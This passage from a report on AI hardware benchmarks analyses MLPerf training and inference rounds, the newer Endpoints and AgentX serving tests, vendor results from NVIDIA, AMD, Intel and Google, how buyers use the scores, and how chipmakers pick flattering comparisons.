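The published graph connects the points with steps instead of a smooth line. A smooth line can pass through speeds that the system never reached, for example where it would have run out of memory. In Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), Kanter said that using steps avoids misstating performance by 20 to 30%.

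Companies can also submit results at any time instead of waiting for a round. The two suites now run side by side. Nutanix described v6.0 as the last inference round in the old format, but v6.1 followed that September.

Version 1.0 appeared in November 2026 and tests agents on tasks from coding sessions and business workflows. In the longer sessions, according to a plot by NVIDIA, the median prompt grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Systems may reuse cached prompts. Unlike AgentX, the test also checks the answers. During the speed run it compares the model's tool calls with reference values, and in a separate run the model fixes real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified collection.

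In its headline result, NVIDIA compares two of its systems running Kimi K3, a large open model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 48 | 32 |
| Requests in progress | 48 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Average speed per user, tokens per second | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| 90th-percentile time to first token | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
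| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 37 | 410 |

The last row shows an 11-fold gain per unit of power, and NVIDIA claims "over 10x". The gain per GPU is larger, at 28-fold, because each Rubin GPU accounts for about 2.5 times as much power. The Rubin figures were provisional because MLCommons had not finished reviewing them.

Koparkar's description of the two systems as having the same response speed is roughly true of their average pace, but the slowest tenth of requests on the Rubin system waited at least 4.7 seconds for a first token, twice as long as on the GB300. The GB300 also exceeded the required pace of 50 by 12%. With a few more users, it might have run closer to that pace and produced more tokens, though probably not enough to close much of the 11-fold gap.

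The comparison's position on the curve matters more. At 50 tokens per second the GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, so it was close to its limit, like system A at 25 milliseconds. In the September inference round, a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The tests used different models and measures, so the two gains can't be compared directly. Still, a buyer whose users would accept a slower pace should expect much less than a tenfold improvement. The full curve lets that buyer look up the point that matches that pace, but a company can still announce the most flattering one.

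### What the serving tests still miss

AgentX and Endpoints v1.0 have largely closed two old gaps, cached prompts and long agent sessions, but they only partly cover mixed traffic. AgentX contains only coding. Endpoints adds business workflows, but a commercial service may also handle short chats, long documents and overnight batch jobs on the same machines, and these workloads have conflicting demands.

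Both benchmarks also drop the random arrivals that MLPerf's server scenario has used since 2019. They hold the number of simultaneous users or agents constant, so a slow system receives fewer requests. On a real website, people keep arriving while the system is behind, and the queue grows. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* itself warns that delays rise sharply as a system nears full use. A constant load can show how a system performs when busy, but not how it handles a sudden burst of requests. NVIDIA's comparison also uses the average speed per user, whereas the older tests require 99% of answers to meet the limit, so some users may have had much slower service than the table suggests.

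AgentX deliberately stops unrelated sessions from sharing cached text, while the business workflows in Endpoints reuse the same instructions and tool descriptions. Real services probably have some of both. A system whose software shares caches well between users could look better on Endpoints than on AgentX for this reason alone.

People who rent a model still risk getting a less accurate version of it. Providers can cut costs by rounding the weights more coarsely or shortening the answers, and some have bugs. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, compared 103 commercial endpoints with the company's own copies of the same models on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. Twenty-four endpoints scored significantly lower. The combined score has an average margin of error of about 4.3 points either way, so the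 test could easily miss smaller losses, including some larger than the 1% that MLPerf usually allows.

Endpoints could catch such losses, because an entry has to reach a quality target. But the checker's file layout has only one accuracy result for each curve, and an entrant may use different settings at every point, so losses at some points could be missed. Comparing tool calls during the speed runs, as version 1.0 does, is a good partial solution. However, it only helps with services whose owners enter, and a provider that has quietly reduced its model's accuracy has little reason to enter.

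## How chipmakers, software teams and buyers use the results

MLPerf has had its clearest effect on software. Companies tune their code before each round, and much of that work later speeds up customers' machines. There is much less evidence that the tests have changed chip designs, and few buyers explain how much weight they give a score. Chipmakers also advertise with the results, and because each company chooses which tests to enter, several can claim victory after the same round.

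### Faster software on the same chips

NVIDIA's GB300 racks became up to 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 between inference rounds v5.1 and v6.0, which were about six months apart. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* gives the per-GPU gain in the server scenario as 2.77 times. The gains were smaller on three other tests, according to NVIDIA figures reported by the news site index.vn. The first v5.1 figure in the table is the v6.0 result divided by 2.77.

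| Test | v5.1, tokens per second per GPU | v6.0, tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | About 2,910 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

In v5.1, DeepSeek-R1 ran half as fast under the server time limits as it did offline, and in v6.0 it ran 82% as fast. Much of the 2.77-fold server gain therefore came from narrowing that gap. The model and the rack were both new to the suite in v5.1, so NVIDIA probably had little time to tune for the limits before that round. The 1.68-fold offline gain is more relevant to an owner who only processes documents overnight.

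According to The Decoder, NVIDIA's main changes were to speed up and fuse basic operations, separate prefill from decode, spread the model's experts over more GPUs, and generate several tokens at once when small batches left the chips underused. Llama 3.1 405B has no experts to spread, which may be one reason it gained less.

NVIDIA's software improved performance by a further factor of up to 1.6 between v6.0 and v6.1, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Other chipmakers report smaller gains. Intel's Arc Pro B60, a workstation GPU, gained up to 18% between v5.1 and v6.0. AMD reports that in the seven months before Training v6.0 its MI355X became 19% faster at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and 13% faster at pretraining Llama 3.1 8B. AMD also switched these tests to 4-bit numbers in that round, so only part of its gain came from better code.

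New chips have the most room for improvement. AMD launched the MI355X six weeks before the deadline for Inference v5.1 and called its first results preliminary. NAND Research concludes that a GPU platform can become more valuable after a customer buys it. That is true if the customer can install the same software and runs similar models.

### What reaches customers

A company that enters a system as "available" must use software that it supports for general use. Open-source code normally has to come from the project's official repository. A beta release can qualify if its optimizations will go into a later official release. Customers can therefore get the software, but they would not necessarily run it with the same settings.

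AMD's MLPerf entries combine general-purpose software with setups specific to each test. *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) explains how to repeat the company's training runs. The language-model runs use Primus, AMD's public software for training large models, which customers can also use to train their own. Each test also has its own container image, a package of the software and settings for that run.

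| Work | Where customers can find it | Made for the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate settings for prefill and decode | NVIDIA's open-source Dynamo | No |
| Conversion of models to 4-bit numbers | NVIDIA's TensorRT Model Optimizer | No |
| Faster matrix, attention and communication code | AMD's Primus-Turbo | No |
| Complete setups for AMD's training entries | Public container images | Yes |
| AMD's 4-bit weights for Llama 2 70B | Public download with "6.0MLPerf" in its name | Yes |

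AMD's setup also runs a script that adjusts the machine before every training run. A customer who trains another model with Primus gets the faster operations, but may have to find good settings for their own machine. AMD's downloadable 4-bit Llama weights are useful only to people who want to run that model. According to Mathews, AMD also published container images and quantized weights for its v6.1 inference entries.

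Public code makes results easier to repeat. AMD says ten partners submitted training results on its chips in v6.0 and came within 6% of AMD's own times on the two language-model tests. This is good evidence that the speeds do not depend on one unusually fast machine in AMD's laboratory. The partners ran the same tests as AMD, so their results do not show how much of the tuning would help with other models.

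Running published code on a different system can still take work. KRAI adapted NVIDIA's code from Training v5.0 for Isambard AI, a British public supercomputer. In a statement published by MLCommons, KRAI says the machine did not support two plug-ins the code relied on, so its engineers had to rewrite that part before they could start improving performance.

Some teams enter to test software that chipmakers do not control. Tiny Corp trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI350 chips with its own library, tinygrad, and its own driver, the program that lets other software control the chip. Tiny Corp says its driver was faster than the standard one but gives no figure. For the reinforcement-learning test in Training v6.1, NVIDIA submitted results with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, as well as with its own TensorRT-LLM. Results like these show customers who have already chosen their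 software how fast it runs.

### Effects on chip design

Chipmakers mostly use MLPerf to demonstrate features that their chips already have. AMD said its v5.1 results were the first on an industry-standard benchmark to use the 4-bit format MXFP4, and that they confirmed its new chip was fast and accurate. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes the GB300's speedup of up to 1.6 times over the GB200 in Training v6.0 to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit.

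Designers probably did not aim at these particular tests, because chips take years to design and the GB300 rack and DeepSeek-R1 entered the inference suite in the same round. They may well have aimed at the same kind of model, since chipmakers and MLPerf's working groups follow the same customers. For example, NVIDIA uses the DeepSeek-V3 test to promote NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, but customers with mixture-of-experts models would want fast connections even without MLPerf.

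MLPerf may have had more influence on number formats. Under its accuracy rules, submitters benefit from using the coarsest format that passes, which encourages 4-bit arithmetic. But demand from customers for cheaper tokens encourages it too, and the two effects are hard to separate. NVIDIA has also used its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, outside the tests, to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights.

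DeepBench's single operations are more practical for early chip design than a complete MLPerf test, because a full training run would take far too long to simulate. The newer end-to-end tests are probably more useful for tuning a finished chip and deciding what to improve in the next one.

Chipmakers also influence the tests. AMD led the development of the Llama 3.1 8B pretraining test and later advertised coming within 6% of NVIDIA's B200 on it. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that NVIDIA was leading the work to define Endpoints, the benchmark NVIDIA used that November to claim a tenfold gain. Rivals belong to the same consortium and can object to an unfair design, but a company that helps build a test learns early how the model behaves on its chips, which is an advantage in the first rounds.

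### How buyers use the tests

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory that buys some of the world's largest computers, includes MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B training test in its own list of benchmarks. LLNL's *Benchmark Overview* pairs it with ScaFFold, a test that represents newer scientific models, such as those for inverse design (working back from a desired result to a design that produces it). The rules refer to a "proposed architecture", which suggests the laboratory uses the list to judge bids for a new machine, but LLNL does not name the purchase or say how much each test counts.

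LLNL's rules describe two kinds of result:

- **Baseline.** The vendor runs the supplied code without changing it. It may adjust compiler options, generally substitute libraries and divide the work among the chips differently. If the code will not run on the proposed machine, the vendor may make limited changes.
- **Optimized.** The vendor may rewrite code aggressively, as long as it keeps the fundamental algorithms and the program still passes its validation tests.

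Specialists then review the optimizations. LLNL gives more weight to changes that would also help its own applications, and less to loops rewritten by hand for one type of chip. MLPerf's closed division makes no such distinction, so an equivalent speedup counts fully even if it helps only one model.

A published closed result is closer to LLNL's optimized result than to its baseline, because chipmakers' engineers have usually spent months tuning the code. The baseline shows what a scientist could expect without that help. Blott and colleagues had asked for a similar untuned figure in 2019. But the baseline is also biased, because the supplied MLPerf code uses NVIDIA's NeMo and CUDA software, and a vendor with different chips has to adapt the code before running it.

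Much less is known about private purchases. StorageReview writes that MLPerf numbers "often guide massive purchasing decisions" but gives no example. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* recommends using the scores to choose hardware and illustrates this with AMD's own results. It shows how companies present the scores to buyers but doesn't document how buyers use them.

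In its post on Training v6.0, NVIDIA names several customers, including Cohere, which trained three times as fast on GB200 racks, and Higgsfield, which cut its training time by 30%. Neither figure is an MLPerf result, and NVIDIA does not claim that either company chose its hardware because of MLPerf scores. A buyer with a similar job might learn more from these cases than from a benchmark if the companies published what they had compared.

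Some evidence suggests that customers ask for results that match their own work. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that many of Google's TPU customers wanted results on AgentX, the coding-agent test described earlier. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which runs AgentX, so they have an interest in reporting this demand. But the request makes sense for anyone who serves coding agents.

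Owners can also use the tests to check a machine after buying it. Arunachalam and colleagues advise people who repeat AMD's runs to compare their throughput with AMD's, because a much lower figure points to a hardware fault or wrong settings. This may be the most dependable use of a published score, because the owner runs the same model on the same kind of machine, so it doesn't matter whether the model resembles their daily work.

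### Which tests companies enter

Only NVIDIA's chips had results on all seven tests in MLPerf Training v6.0 and v6.1. In v6.1, 80% of closed-division entries ran on NVIDIA hardware.

Entries differ in the size of the machine. In v6.0, Fujitsu fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a single system in about 30 minutes. NVIDIA (2026) lists a record of 0.4 minutes on the same test with 512 GPUs. That test was open to machines of both sizes, but MLCommons gave 256 GPUs as the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B. Vultr, a cloud company, and TTA, a Korean standards association, each entered single servers, so they kept to smaller models.

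A company may also skip a test because it needs more time. AMD apparently did this with DeepSeek-R1, which it skipped in Inference v6.0 and entered one round later. In April 2026, a buyer still had no official result for an AMD chip on that model and would have had to ask AMD for a figure or run the test themselves.

Google's choices are harder to explain. According to Key Context, it entered its Trillium TPU in Inference v5.0 in April 2025, entered no TPU in v5.1, and did not enter its newer Ironwood in v6.0. In Training v6.0, Google entered only the DeepSeek-V3 test, saying that the model matches the designs its customers use. Its statement refers to NVLink, so the entry ran on NVIDIA GPUs, and the reason Google gave doesn't explain that choice of chip. Google did enter Ironwood in Training v6.1.

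The first independent inference results for Google's Ironwood chip appeared outside MLPerf. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported in September that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 on the InferenceX benchmark. Every chip ran the same model, Qwen 3.5 397B, at 8-bit precision. This made the comparison equal in precision but excluded the 4-bit formats in which NVIDIA's chips are fastest. Customers who can accept 4-bit accuracy might find Google's advantage smaller or gone.

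SemiAnalysis also compared Ironwood with the GB300 NVL72, but called the comparison "Apples to Bananas" because the NVIDIA rack used separate chips for prefill and decode and the TPUs did not. MLPerf lets entrants make such choices themselves, on the grounds that the speed of the whole system is what matters. SemiAnalysis' equal-precision test is better for comparing the chips, while MLPerf's is better for comparing the fastest service each company can build.

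### Three headlines from one round

The Decoder describes how NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each emphasized comparisons that suited them in MLPerf Inference v6.0. NVIDIA pointed to its record totals on DeepSeek-R1, a test AMD did not enter, and to its 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other entrants combined. A count of wins favours a company that enters every test, because some tests have little competition.

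AMD concentrated on servers with eight GPUs. The table uses AMD's figures to show the speed of its MI355X as a percentage of the speed of two NVIDIA chips.

| Test | Compared with the B200 | Compared with the newer B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 115% | 82% |

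AMD can use these figures to advertise a 19% lead, and NVIDIA can advertise a 22% lead by choosing the last row and the B300. Both claims would be accurate. A buyer needs the row that matches their model and response time, as well as the prices, because a chip with 82% of the speed is the better purchase if it costs 70% as much to own and run.

AMD also advertised passing a million tokens per second, which took up to 94 GPUs, and a 3.1-fold gain over its previous chip, the MI325X. The 3.1-fold figure is useful to MI325X owners who are thinking of upgrading, but it doesn't show how AMD compares with its rivals.

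Intel reported that its new Arc Pro B70 was up to 1.8 times as fast as its own B60. It also stressed that it was the only maker of server processors to submit results for CPUs running without accelerators, and that more than half of all entries used its Xeon processors as hosts. The host figure reflects Intel's share of the server market rather than the Xeon's speed, because accelerators do most of the computing in those entries.

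An "up to" speed claim usually comes from the best test. For Training v6.1, NVIDIA claimed in its headline that Vera Rubin delivered up to twice the performance per GPU of the GB300. On DeepSeek-V3, with 1,024 GPUs in each system, training time fell from 8.03 minutes to 4.14, a 1.94-fold gain. On the other six tests, the gains ranged from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold. NVIDIA published all seven results, so readers can see that a 1.5-fold gain is more typical. It also published faster times on three tests from runs with newer software, but MLCommons had not verified them.

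Some claims are misleading or wrong. When AMD announced its Training v6.0 results, it said that a 512-GPU entry from Oracle matched the scale of NVIDIA's largest training submission. That was true only of the image-generation test, FLUX.1. NVIDIA used 8,192 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3 in the same round.

The server maker ASUSTeK seems to have listed a result under the wrong test in its statement on v6.0. It reports 84.85 on "DeepSeek 671B" for a server with eight GPUs. If the figure is in minutes, like the others, it cannot be right. The same test took about 118 GPU-hours on 256 of NVIDIA's GB300s, which would be nearly 15 hours on eight. The result probably belongs to GPT-OSS 20B, which took the cloud company Lambda 96.46 minutes on eight B200s. MLCommons publishes such statements beside the results and notes that they do not reflect its views, so readers should check them against the official table.

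### Reading one result

Arunachalam and colleagues published part of the log from one run in AMD's Llama 3.1 8B entry for Training v6.0.

| Item | AMD's run | What a reader should know |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Closed | Compare it only with other closed results |
| Availability | Blank in the log | The official results table gives the category |
| Chips | 8 MI355X in one server | The result does not test the network between servers |
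| Lowest precision | MXFP4, a 4-bit format | Other parts of the model may use more bits |
| Software | ROCm 7.2.2 or later, with Primus | A newer version may be faster |
| Final loss | 3.291 | The run met the target of 3.3 |
| Training examples used | 184,320 | Most of AMD's runs needed this number |

The blank availability field matters little here, because customers could already rent MI355X servers from Vultr by June 2026.

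The log's timestamps for the start and end of training are 5,178,140 milliseconds, or 86.3 minutes, apart. This excludes the 70 seconds between the end of setup and the start of the clock. It is also only an estimate of the official score, which averages eight of AMD's ten runs.

Dividing 184,320 examples by 5,178 seconds gives 35.6 examples per second, which matches the log, but the guide's text gives 30.7. At that speed the run would have taken 100 minutes instead of 86, so the lower figure probably comes from an older or slower run. An owner who checked a new server against 30.7 could miss a 14% loss of speed.

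A fair comparison with this run needs a system of similar size. AMD's eight chips used 11.5 GPU-hours, while CoreWeave trained the same model on 64 of NVIDIA's B200s in 16.54 minutes, or 17.6 GPU-hours. Comparing these totals is unfair to the larger system, for the reasons given earlier, and exaggerates the relative efficiency of AMD's chip. In AMD's own comparison of the two platforms, the MI355X was up to 6% slower than the B200.

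An inference result also applies to a particular scenario. For the offline scenario, NVIDIA lists 1,046,150 tokens per second for GPT-OSS 120B on a Nebius rack with 72 GB300s, or about 14,530 per GPU. The required accuracy was 99% of 83.13%, or 82.3%. NVIDIA lists TensorRT as the software but gives no version or number format.

Readers can look for such details in MLCommons' interactive results table by expanding the columns beside the system's name. MLCommons warns it sometimes changes results after publication, so anyone who quotes a score should record the date and the entry number. Koparkar gives both for NVIDIA's Training v6.1 results, which makes those claims easier to check.
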